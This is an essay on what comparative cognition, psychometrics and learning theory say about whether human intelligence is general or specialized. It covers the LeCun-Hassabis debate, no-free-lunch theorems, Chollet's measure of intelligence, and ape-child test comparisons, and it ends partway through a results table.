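# What comparative cognition says about general versus specialized intelligence in AI

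## The question and the meanings of "general" and "specialized"

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species, including humans, perceive, remember, learn and reason. One of its oldest problems is why humans do so many things that no other ape does. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, and DNA gives estimates of when they split. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, and *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* dates it to about 7 million. Human brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give average braincase volumes of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees and 1,330 for living humans.

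Only humans have mathematics, cities and science, but these are achievements of populations, which complicates comparison with other species. In *Unraveling the evolution of uniquely human cognition*, MacLean (2016) points out that nobody's brain comes wired for calculus and that no single person invented such things from nothing. They developed through small additions over thousands of years. Researchers call this process cumulative culture, in which knowledge and techniques improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent. MacLean quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy about a child who survives alone on a desert island until adulthood. They suspect that this adult's cognitive skills "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes.

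Nobody can run that experiment, but people have done something like the reverse by raising apes. These apes do better on tests than other apes but still fall clearly short of humans, which *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) takes as strong evidence of inherited differences. We therefore have to explain both why a human child learns what an ape in the same house does not, and how human groups accumulated so much for the child to learn.

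People who forecast AI progress care about human evolution because it is the only known case in which ape-like minds turned into minds that do science. If one general change produced the whole difference, AI developers who found its counterpart might see many abilities arrive together, perhaps abruptly. If many separate adaptations produced it, developers might have to work on each ability separately. The answer therefore bears on the dispute over the speed and smoothness of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The argument from apes to AI forecasts has several steps. An early one is the premise that human intelligence is general, which the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have publicly debated.

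### Four questions behind one word

Much of the trouble comes from the word "general", which people use to answer at least four different questions.

1. How broad is performance? Breadth of performance is how many kinds of task a system can do or learn, whatever mechanism it uses.
2. What kind of mechanism does the work? A mental process is domain-general if it serves for problems of many kinds, as working memory (the ability to hold a few items in mind) and learning speed do. It is domain-specific if it has a shape that suits one kind of problem and serves only for that kind. Recognising faces is the usual example.
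3. What did the mechanism evolve for? A specialized adaptation is a trait that natural selection built because it solved one particular problem.
4. Did the change from ape to human have one cause or many?

The answers need not go together. A broad mind could lack a domain-general mechanism, and a domain-general mechanism could have evolved for a particular purpose or through several smaller changes.

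"General" and "specialized" can describe the breadth of problems a mind solves or the mechanisms it uses to solve them. A desert ant that has wandered far over ground without landmarks walks straight home because its nervous system has in effect added up the directions and distances of the outward trip. Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, call this dedicated intelligence, meaning good design for a fixed set of problems, and contrast it with improvisational intelligence, the ability to improvise solutions to new problems. The ant's mechanism is specialized and its performance is narrow. But a mind with many dedicated programs can solve a broader range of problems than a mind with few. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that humans may have reached improvisational intelligence by bundling more and more specialized programs inside an architecture that regulates how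 information from one affects another. The result would be a general learner built from specialized parts, and an observer who saw only its breadth could not tell it from a mind with one large all-purpose learning system.

A system with broad abilities can also be uneven. AI systems are often far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look easier.

A trait can also be used for things it did not evolve to do. Primate hands evolved for gripping, but pianists use them to play sonatas. A chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2010) proposes that human mental faculties likewise evolved for causal reasoning and social cooperation, and that people then applied them to abstract subjects through metaphor and by combining old ideas in new ways. Laland and Seed mention a more specific possibility, that the abilities behind the nested structure of grammar first evolved for processing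 food and making tools. If something like this is right, a mechanism that evolved for one job now does many.

Reading shows the opposite combination, a domain-specific skill that is not a specialized adaptation. Literate adults read quickly and effortlessly, can hardly look at a word without reading it, and have distinctive neural circuitry for the skill. But writing is far too recent for reading to have evolved by natural selection. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) distinguishes primary modules from secondary ones. A primary module is an evolved special-purpose unit, such as a young cat's tendency to pounce on small moving things. A secondary module is a skill that an individual learns with effort and practises until it becomes automatic. Some chimpanzees automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees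 from communities without tools do not. Both kinds of module look fast and effortless, so speed and ease are poor evidence that a skill evolved. Variation between individuals and populations is a better clue, because it suggests that the skill is learned.

"Module" also has more than one meaning. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 account, a module is fast, automatic and largely closed to information from the rest of the mind. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, propose a looser concept based on functional specialization, which doesn't require a module to be automatic or closed off. There would be hardly any room for general intelligence in a mind made up entirely of Fodor's modules, but there might be plenty if the modules were of the looser kind. Burkart and colleagues think this difference in definition explains much of the long argument over whether the mind is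 "massively modular".

The easiest mistake in arguments about AI is to confuse a single cause with a general mechanism. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, call a theory a "silver bullet" if it holds that one specific adaptation, such as social reasoning or hierarchical grammar, set off everything else. Such a theory proposes a single, domain-specific cause. One can just as easily imagine many causes with a domain-general result, such as a thousand mutations over millions of years that each enlarge memory a little. A forecaster would expect different things from AI in the two cases. If one specific ability sets off the rest, a system without it might stay unimpressive until somebody adds it. Ability would instead rise gradually in all domains if it came from many small increases in a general capacity.

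Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, adds one more sense of "general". People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers call this pattern a positive manifold when all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. The general factor, g, summarizes this tendency statistically. The same calculation across species, treating each species as an individual, gives a factor written as a capital G. Neither factor is a mechanism that produces the correlations. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and does not license conclusions about how cognition works or evolved. Laland and Seed make the narrower point that, in tests on animals, differences in eyesight or manual dexterity could in principle produce correlated scores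 without any shared process of thought.

### Three answers

One answer is that humans have more of a general capacity that other primates also have. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe it as information capacity, roughly how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They argue that genetic changes raised this capacity throughout the human brain, and that the increase altered language, tool use, social reasoning and other abilities together. On this view, a difference of degree can become a difference in kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the pattern ABAB, which an animal cannot recognise, however long it looks, if it can hold fewer than four items in memory. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, an announcement of Cantlon and Piantadosi's paper, connects the idea to AI, where larger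 learning systems often perform much better.

A second answer is that natural selection gave humans many specialized adaptations. Cosmides and Tooby hold that the human mind contains a large and varied set of evolved programs, each for one class of problem that mattered to our ancestors, such as acquiring grammar, finding a mate, avoiding bad food, or navigating. They think these programs account for a very large part of intelligent behaviour. They accept that humans also improvise, but think improvisation is harder to explain.

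The third answer is that culture matters most. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes more from sharing information in communities and networks across generations than from individuals' innate intelligence. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, extend the argument to political, legal and scientific institutions, which can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

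These answers are more compatible than their slogans suggest. Culture needs brains that can absorb it, and proponents of the cultural explanation disagree about what made that possible. Some name particular social adaptations, such as joint attention (two individuals attending to the same thing and knowing it), while others name a broad gain in learning and memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi consider their own theory compatible with the second version. Laland and Seed see humans as all-rounders and decline to single out one trait. In their view, human abilities strengthen one another during childhood, over cultural history and over genetic evolution. For example, language helps a child plan, and understanding other minds helps the child learn language.

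The answers lead to different expectations about brain anatomy. The size of one part of a body usually changes in a regular way with the size of another part or of the whole, a relation biologists call allometry. If selection enlarged a general capacity, one might expect the parts of the brain to have grown together, which is called concerted evolution. Many specialized adaptations would fit better with mosaic evolution, in which some parts change independently of the others. The link is loose, however. Laland and Seed warn that selection for a particular ability can enlarge the whole brain, in which case a search for unusually large parts would miss it.

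### What living species can and cannot show

The basic method is to compare related species to infer when a trait evolved. If humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas all have a trait, their common ancestor probably had it too. If only humans have it, it probably arose on the human line after the split. Studying living apes can therefore rule out candidates for what makes humans distinctive. Until about 2000, most researchers believed that only humans understand others as having perceptions and intentions. MacLean recounts that experimenters then let chimpanzees compete with other chimpanzees instead of asking them to cooperate with people, and found the first positive evidence that chimpanzees take another's perspective. Some researchers still dispute that reading. If it is correct, basic perspective-taking cannot by itself be what separates humans from apes. As far as Laland and Seed know,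 later research has shown every scientific attempt to isolate a uniquely human ability to be inflated.

Reconstructing what did happen is harder, partly because chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as humans have since the two lines split. *Hand before foot?*, a paper on the evolution of hands and feet, notes that we cannot know how closely chimpanzees resemble the common ancestor. Bonobos are equally close relatives of humans. According to MacLean, chimpanzees do better on tests of tool use, causal reasoning and spatial memory, while bonobos are less aggressive and do better on some measures of cooperation and of understanding other minds. The human line therefore had to acquire social tolerance if the common ancestor was like a chimpanzee, but may have had it from the start if the ancestor was like a bonobo. Skull growth favours the chimpanzee model, since gorillas share the chimpanzee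 pattern and bonobos depart from it, but MacLean reports no strong consensus.

The cause of a difference in test scores is also hard to infer from the scores alone. It might be the ability the experimenter meant to test, working memory, self-control, or motivation. Practice affects scores too. In 2007 a highly trained young chimpanzee beat university students at a spatial working memory task, but when other researchers later gave students comparable training, the students did substantially better than the chimpanzee. Results also depend on which humans and which apes take the test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that psychologists had assumed exact counting was a universal human capacity until studies across cultures showed that it depends on having number words. It also cites research in which differences in social tolerance among chimpanzees were larger than the supposed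 differences between species.

The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of living species between chimpanzees and modern humans. All the other hominins, the species on the human side of the split, are extinct, so nobody can give them a memory test. Tattersall and colleagues list average braincase volumes of 446 millilitres for *Australopithecus afarensis*, 959 for *Homo erectus* and 1,415 for Neanderthals, the last somewhat above the average for people today. Skulls show brain size and some surface shape, but Tattersall and colleagues judge that casts of the braincase come nowhere close to providing even basic information about brain function. Stone tools preserve traces of only some behaviour. The total difference between chimpanzees and modern humans could therefore have come from one jump or from a long series of steps, in almost any order. That difference looks wide partly because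 the species that once filled it died out. Laland and Seed observe that our ancestors would have appeared less exceptional before those extinctions.

For traits that vary across many species, biologists can fit a trend to the other primates, say between brain size and some ability, and check whether humans fall where it predicts. MacLean recommends this approach, but with great caution about causes when humans fall far from the trend. Human cognition as a whole, however, evolved only once, so there is no second case to compare it with. That case is also not a random sample, because only a world where minds like ours evolved contains anyone to study the question. This observer selection effect means that our existence cannot show whether evolution produces such minds easily or almost never.

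## Whether human intelligence is general at all

In a podcast interview in late 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). LeCun and three colleagues then argued at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, also calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless, though he exempts g, the statistical factor from mental testing. If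 they are right, human evolution is a poor precedent for general AI, because it never produced a general intelligence.

### The case that humans are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution tuned humans to the skills they needed to survive in the physical world. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. In their view, walking is a very difficult problem that feels easy to us because our ancestors' lives depended on it.

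Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that humans do badly outside this range. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player of all time, but he loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that many animals do things humans cannot do well, such as echolocation.

According to this argument, people overlook all this because they cannot see their own blind spots. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes LeCun as saying "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine". This is a good reason to distrust our impression of ourselves, but it is not evidence of how much we are missing. The examples Goldfeder and colleagues give are all weaknesses people already know about.

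The last premise Goldfeder and colleagues use is the "no free lunch" theorem, which rules out a single learning algorithm that works best on every problem. They argue that a definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable is therefore impossible to satisfy, and that a definition that covers less is not about generality.

### What the no free lunch theorem rules out

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with a small example. You eat porridge every morning and try to predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only your record of earlier mornings. Over three mornings, there are eight possible histories. We can compare a rule that predicts the same as yesterday with one that predicts the opposite. Both rules guess "tasty" on the first morning.

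| What happens | Errors of "same as yesterday" | Errors of "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **12 of 24** | **12 of 24** |

Both rules do exactly as well as tossing a coin. Each of the 128 possible prediction rules makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. In the general theorem, a learner choosing among *k* labels gets, on average, a fraction (*k* − 1)/*k* of the cases it has not yet seen wrong, whatever its method.

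The tie depends on giving all eight histories equal weight, which amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. You can't predict the third morning from two tasty ones, because TTT and TTN are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that on the same assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

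A little regularity in the world is enough to break the tie. If the porridge changes at most once in three days, TNT and NTN cannot occur, so "same as yesterday" makes 7 errors in 18 predictions and "opposite of yesterday" makes 11.

However, David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, insists that how well an algorithm does depends on how well its assumptions fit the problems it meets, so it isn't enough to point out that the world has some structure. If the porridge alternated, for example, the second rule would win. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems*, Wolpert (2020) calls the equal weighting a mathematical tool and denies that it describes the real world.

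Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a weaker version of the theorem that doesn't require equal weighting. In this version, any rule that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such rule does well. Every such rule therefore has a bias. This partly supports Goldfeder and colleagues, but it doesn't show how many of the problems that actually occur one bias can serve.

Some evidence suggests that one bias can help with many kinds of problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when all problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling which options earn which scores always produces another problem in the set. Problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to meet this condition. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem,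 Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They found that real datasets from many fields compress well, whereas nearly all random ones do not. They also rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and networks designed for vision learned them well even though the tables had no spatial structure. Apparently a preference for simple patterns is useful in fields that look unrelated.

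Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument for specialization is that a system with finite energy should perform better if it concentrates on a few tasks than if it spreads the same energy over many. They would therefore use separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. This argument doesn't need the no free lunch theorem and is more persuasive than the one that does, but it too depends on how much the tasks have in common. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for capacity.

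### General and universal intelligence

Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. According to The Decoder, he objects that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares brains and large AI models to Turing machines, idealized computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation.

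The term "universal intelligence" comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then make "wide" as wide as possible:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

π (pi) is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person. Each μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game, which sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. The weighted sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal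 intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also fits and produces 58. Simple environments count for more, so the tie in the porridge example does not apply here. But this weighting is an assumption. Wolpert makes this point about any preference for short programs, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case.

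Legg and Hutter do not assume that humans would score well on their measure of universal intelligence. Much of the brain handles information from the human senses, and they suggest that some machine learning algorithms might compare well with humans. By this measure, LeCun could easily be right that human intelligence is specialized.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that humans are neither universal nor general in his sense. They doubt that brains are roughly Turing machines, but argue that even if they are, their memory, time and attention are finite, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

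Both sides have chosen a standard that is of little use for comparing minds. Unlimited memory and time make Hassabis's test too easy because, as Legg and Hutter note, a system can eventually solve a problem without much intelligence by trying a vast number of solutions. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that humans differ from apes in how much information they can hold and process, the test also removes that difference by assuming unlimited memory.

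Every finite system, however, can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Suppose the task is to answer yes or no about objects that have ten yes-or-no features. There are 1,024 possible objects and about 10<sup>308</sup> ways to assign the answers. Goldblum and colleagues give a bound that implies at most one in 512 of these assignments can be described in even ten fewer bits than the full list of answers. So nearly all the tasks that humans cannot learn here are arbitrary lists with hardly any pattern, and no other learner could generalize on them either. Goldfeder and colleagues effectively concede this when they propose that AI should aim for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at anything humans do and can also learn tasks beyond the human range "that have utility". They add the utility condition to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks, but they do not define utility.

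### Chollet's middle position

The AI researcher François Chollet avoids both yardsticks by measuring learning over a stated range of tasks. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, taking account of what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. The core of his formula is a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

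Priors are the share of a task's solution already in the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, relative to the length of the solution. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that handles the training examples. Chollet divides generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, weights the result by the skill reached and the value of the task, then averages over possible courses of training and over all tasks in the chosen range.

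A system can therefore be very skilled and still score low. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after 45,000 years of simulated play, but ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. A person who became competent in a few hundred hours would have used information far more efficiently.

Chollet's later tests follow the same idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions an AI system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment with the number humans need. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

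Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is highly specialized when measured against all conceivable tasks. He also thinks it can handle problems far beyond those that shaped it, and that its built-in assumptions are why people learn some things so quickly. Goldfeder and colleagues consider it a contradiction to call such an ability "general" in a limited sense, so this part of the disagreement is about how to use the word.

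### What chess shows

Losing to a computer at chess shows a limit on how well humans play, not on how many kinds of task they can do. A decathlete is versatile despite losing every event to some specialist. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it. Fast Company reports a similar reply from LeCun's critics, who say that humans are generalists compared with calculators even if they are not the best at everything.

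LeCun says humans are bad at chess because they lack the memory and speed to explore many sequences of moves. That would handicap them in any problem that needs a large search, whether or not it resembles anything their ancestors faced, so it also suggests a general limit on ability rather than specialization. Such a limit does reduce the range of tasks people can do when a task has a high minimum standard, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head, but pencil and paper remove much of that limit. Echolocation is even weaker evidence that human intelligence is specialized, since it depends on ears and voice as well as on learning.

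Chollet has better evidence that human intelligence is narrow. People quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a plane. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms, although the number of possible routes is the same. They are also excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively helpless in four. Limited memory may explain part of the drop from two dimensions to four, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between shortest and longest routes. Human ability seems to fall as a task becomes less like ordinary navigation.

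Chess may be evidence of breadth, since humans did not evolve to play it. Hassabis finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, along with science and aircraft. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans adapt well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". If that range includes chess and algebra just because people can learn them, the claim cannot be tested, so the range has to be described in advance. Chollet's list of innate knowledge could define it. The list covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry, whether or not each has its own evolved mental module. Four-dimensional puzzles fall outside this range, but chess fits rather well because it has distinct pieces, a flat board and an opponent with a goal.

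The human ability to learn chess shows breadth of performance, but it is much weaker evidence for a domain-general mechanism, because people may play chess using abilities that evolved for moving around and dealing with rivals.

The size of the space of all computable tasks hardly matters when we compare humans with apes. Humans and chimpanzees both cover a negligible part of it, but humans can learn algebra, navigation by the stars and chess, and chimpanzees cannot. Chollet compares this with physical fitness. Human bodies would fail almost everywhere in the universe, but bodies that evolved on the savanna can also climb Everest and swim across lakes. "General" in this sense is a matter of degree and describes breadth relative to other animals. LeCun's argument is compatible with that breadth, whose origin still needs explaining.

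## Specialized adaptations and the tests on apes and children

Since the 1980s, Cosmides and Tooby have argued that the mind is a collection of specialized adaptations, partly on theoretical grounds and partly from experiments on how people reason when somebody might be cheating. Other researchers have looked for human specializations by giving the same tests to apes and to toddlers, who have not yet been to school.

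### The argument against a purely general learner

Different problems often need different solutions. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, give the example of vervet monkeys. A vervet should climb a tree when it meets a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes when it meets an eagle, and stand on its hind legs and look into the grass when it meets a snake. Vervets have a different alarm call for each predator, because monkeys that heard one general call would not know how to respond. A mechanism that serves conflicting purposes has to compromise, so Cosmides and Tooby expect selection to replace it with several specialized ones. They compare the mind with the body, which has a heart to pump blood and a liver to break down poisons.

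They also make the stronger claim that a mind with only domain-general mechanisms could not have evolved. One difficulty is that a learner has to know what counts as a mistake, and this differs between domains. In evolutionary terms, having sex with a sibling is a mistake, but helping a sibling often isn't. A learner that discovered the harm of incest and generalized it to "avoid siblings" would do badly.

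Some useful knowledge is also impossible to pick up in one lifetime. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when

$$C < rB$$

C is the helper's loss and B is the relative's gain, both in units of reproductive success. r is how closely the two are related, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose that a girl would lose 3 units by helping her brother, and he would gain 4. Selection favours a girl who refuses, since 3 is more than half of 4. But it also favours a brother who tries to persuade her, because his gain of 4 is more than half of her loss, which is 1.5. And it favours a mother who takes his side, because she is equally related to both children and 4 is more than 3. The girl can't learn the right amount of help from anything she sees, and her family has reason to teach her the wrong amount. Natural selection can find the rule because it in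 effect compares the results of different behaviour over thousands of generations.

The last difficulty is the number of possibilities. An animal that can choose among 10 actions at each of 10 steps has 10 billion possible plans. Without some built-in idea of which plans matter, it would have to consider them all, and it would starve before it finished.

These arguments are good reasons to reject a blank slate, but they don't rule out a powerful general learner. Like the no free lunch theorem, the argument about the number of possibilities shows only that a learner needs some assumptions, and a preference for simple patterns is an assumption that isn't tied to any domain. The argument about mistakes shows that evolution must supply several goals, such as finding food and avoiding incest, but one learning system could pursue all of them. The argument about kinship is harder to answer, but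 it applies only to knowledge that people cannot get from experience or from each other, which excludes algebra and boat-building. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be domain-general, as long as they work alongside specialized ones.

Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, argue that if general methods of reasoning were enough for intelligence, computers running those methods at enormous speed should have become intelligent, and they had not. This was a fair description of AI in 2010, but the argument is much weaker now that neural networks with few built-in assumptions about subject matter write software and prove theorems. However, these networks learn from vast amounts of human text, which our ancestors did not have.

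### Reasoning about cheaters

The best-known experiments on evolved specialization use the Wason selection task, a puzzle about if-then rules. Four cards each describe one person, with one fact on each side, and you see only one side of each card. You choose the cards you need to turn over to find out whether anyone has broken the rule. Here are two versions, with the correct choices in bold.

| | "If a person is a biologist, then that person enjoys camping" | "If you go to the concert, then you must pay for a ticket" |
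|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | **biologist** | **went to the concert** |
| Card 2 | lawyer | stayed at home |
| Card 3 | enjoys camping | paid for a ticket |
| Card 4 | **does not enjoy camping** | **did not pay for a ticket** |

Only a biologist who dislikes camping breaks the camping rule, so it doesn't matter what the lawyer likes or what job the person who likes camping has. The concert rule has the same logical form, but most people find it far easier. According to Cosmides and colleagues, only 5 to 30% of people solve problems like the camping one, while 65 to 80% succeed when the rule describes an exchange and breaking it means cheating.

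Familiarity does not seem to explain the difference. People do badly with a rule about familiar things, such as "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice", and well with exchanges they have never heard of, such as cassava root in return for a facial tattoo. Children can detect cheaters at three or four, the youngest age at which researchers can test them. The Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, show the same pattern as people in industrial societies.

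Cosmides and colleagues had predicted this result from evolutionary theory. Trading favours can evolve only if cooperators can recognise and avoid people who take benefits without giving anything back. The researchers therefore propose that humans have an evolved program for reasoning about exchange, with concepts such as "benefit" and "requirement" built in.

This program would not follow ordinary logic. Take the rule "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root". To check it logically, you would turn over the cards "got a tattoo" and "received no cassava root", but to catch someone who took the root without earning it, you would turn over "received cassava root" and "got no tattoo". Cosmides reported in 1989 that most people given rules in this order picked the cards that would expose a cheater, so exchanges do not simply make people more logical.

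In 1985, the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed the main rival explanation, that people learn a broader schema for permission from everyday life. Under this schema, you must meet a condition before you may do something. It covers safety rules and school regulations as well as exchanges. It also accounts for the tattoo result, because it applies whether the sentence mentions the action or the condition first.

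Cosmides and colleagues tested this by keeping the permission rule the same and varying the features that make breaking it cheating: whether the person who broke it would benefit, whether they did it on purpose, and whether the situation made cheating difficult. A theatre owner loses the price of a ticket whether a visitor sneaks in or makes an honest mistake, so a general concern with permission or losses should lead people to look for both. Participants searched for violations at high rates only when this could expose someone who intended to cheat. This is good evidence against a single permission schema for all such rules.

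However, people also do well with rules about precautions, such as wearing protective clothing for dangerous work, even though these rules don't involve cheating. Kaufman explains in *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* that evolutionary psychologists attribute this to a separate module for physical danger. That is possible, but a theory that adds a module for each new success is hard to refute. Cosmides and Tooby would reply that natural selection favors designs that work, whether or not they are economical.

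Another rival is relevance theory, which explains how people decide what a speaker means. In 1995, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that people turn over whichever cards the story makes relevant. They predicted that the right story could make the task easy in any domain, and they produced high success rates with rules unrelated to exchange. Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby responded in 2000 with problems on which the two theories made different predictions. Their results favoured specialized reasoning, though they did not deny that relevance matters elsewhere. Cheater detection remains a plausible specialization after this debate, but the debate also shows that a change of wording can raise performance without an evolved module.

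General ability matters even for problems about cheating. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) gave people many versions of the Wason task. As usual, problems about exchanges and precautions were easier than those about arbitrary rules. But people who did well on one kind of problem tended to do well on the others, and those with higher general intelligence scores did better overall. We would not expect this if people solved problems about cheating using only a specialized module isolated from general intelligence.

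Cosmides and Tooby (2015) argue that if humans have a special mechanism for social exchange, such as cheater detection, any general intelligence they have must be relatively weak, because a powerful one would make the mechanism unnecessary. This doesn't follow. Our ancestors might have needed to detect cheaters long before they had much general intelligence, and evolution often keeps old mechanisms. A specialized mechanism can also be useful because it is fast, just as memorizing 7 × 8 helps people who could work it out by addition.

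Whether cheater detection is a module also depends on the definition. By Barrett and Kurzban's looser standard, it is one if it has procedures that suit exchanges, even if it is slow or depends on learning. But under that standard, calling something a module is less informative. A heart has one function, yet it pumps blood for running, digestion and thought. Working memory could likewise be a module and still be useful for almost every problem.

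The Wason experiments tested only humans, so they cannot show which specializations, if any, arose after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Researchers have to test other species to find that out.

### The same tests for children and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) is the most influential comparison of this kind. It tests the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", which holds that human children have special social skills for learning from others, communicating, and understanding what others want or know. On this view, these skills develop early, and children use them to absorb their group's knowledge, including its mathematics and tools. A specialized adaptation would therefore lead to a very broad range of abilities. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's terms, this is a "silver bullet" theory.

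Herrmann and colleagues contrasted the cultural intelligence hypothesis with the hypothesis that larger brains gave humans general advantages, such as better memory and faster learning. They argued that general advantages should put children equally far ahead of apes in every domain. The cultural intelligence hypothesis instead predicts that at some age before they start school, children deal with the physical world about as well as apes do but are already far better at dealing with other minds.

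The team tested 106 chimpanzees in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each took the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks, over several days. In one physical task, the experimenter hid a reward under one of three cups and then moved the cups around. In another, she shook two cups, and only the one with the reward rattled. In one social task, she pointed or looked at the cup that held the reward. In another, she showed how to get a reward out of a tube. The apes tried to bite the tube or break it open, while the toddlers copied her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*.

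The table gives the percentage of correct responses. The "guessing" column comes from *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012), a later study that used the tests on monkeys. It gives the score expected from random choice or, for gaze following, how often monkeys looked up without a cue.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans | Guessing | Ahead: children or chimpanzees? |
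|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | | | | | |
| Remember where rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 | 33 | neither |
| Track a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 | 33 | children |
| Track a reward on a rotating tray | 55 | 56 | 46 | 33 | neither |
| Track a reward when cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 | 33 | chimpanzees |
| Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 | 50 | neither |
| Choose the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 | 50 | chimpanzees |
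| Find a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 | 50 | children |
| Find a reward from the bump it makes | 83 | 68 | 64 | 50 | children |
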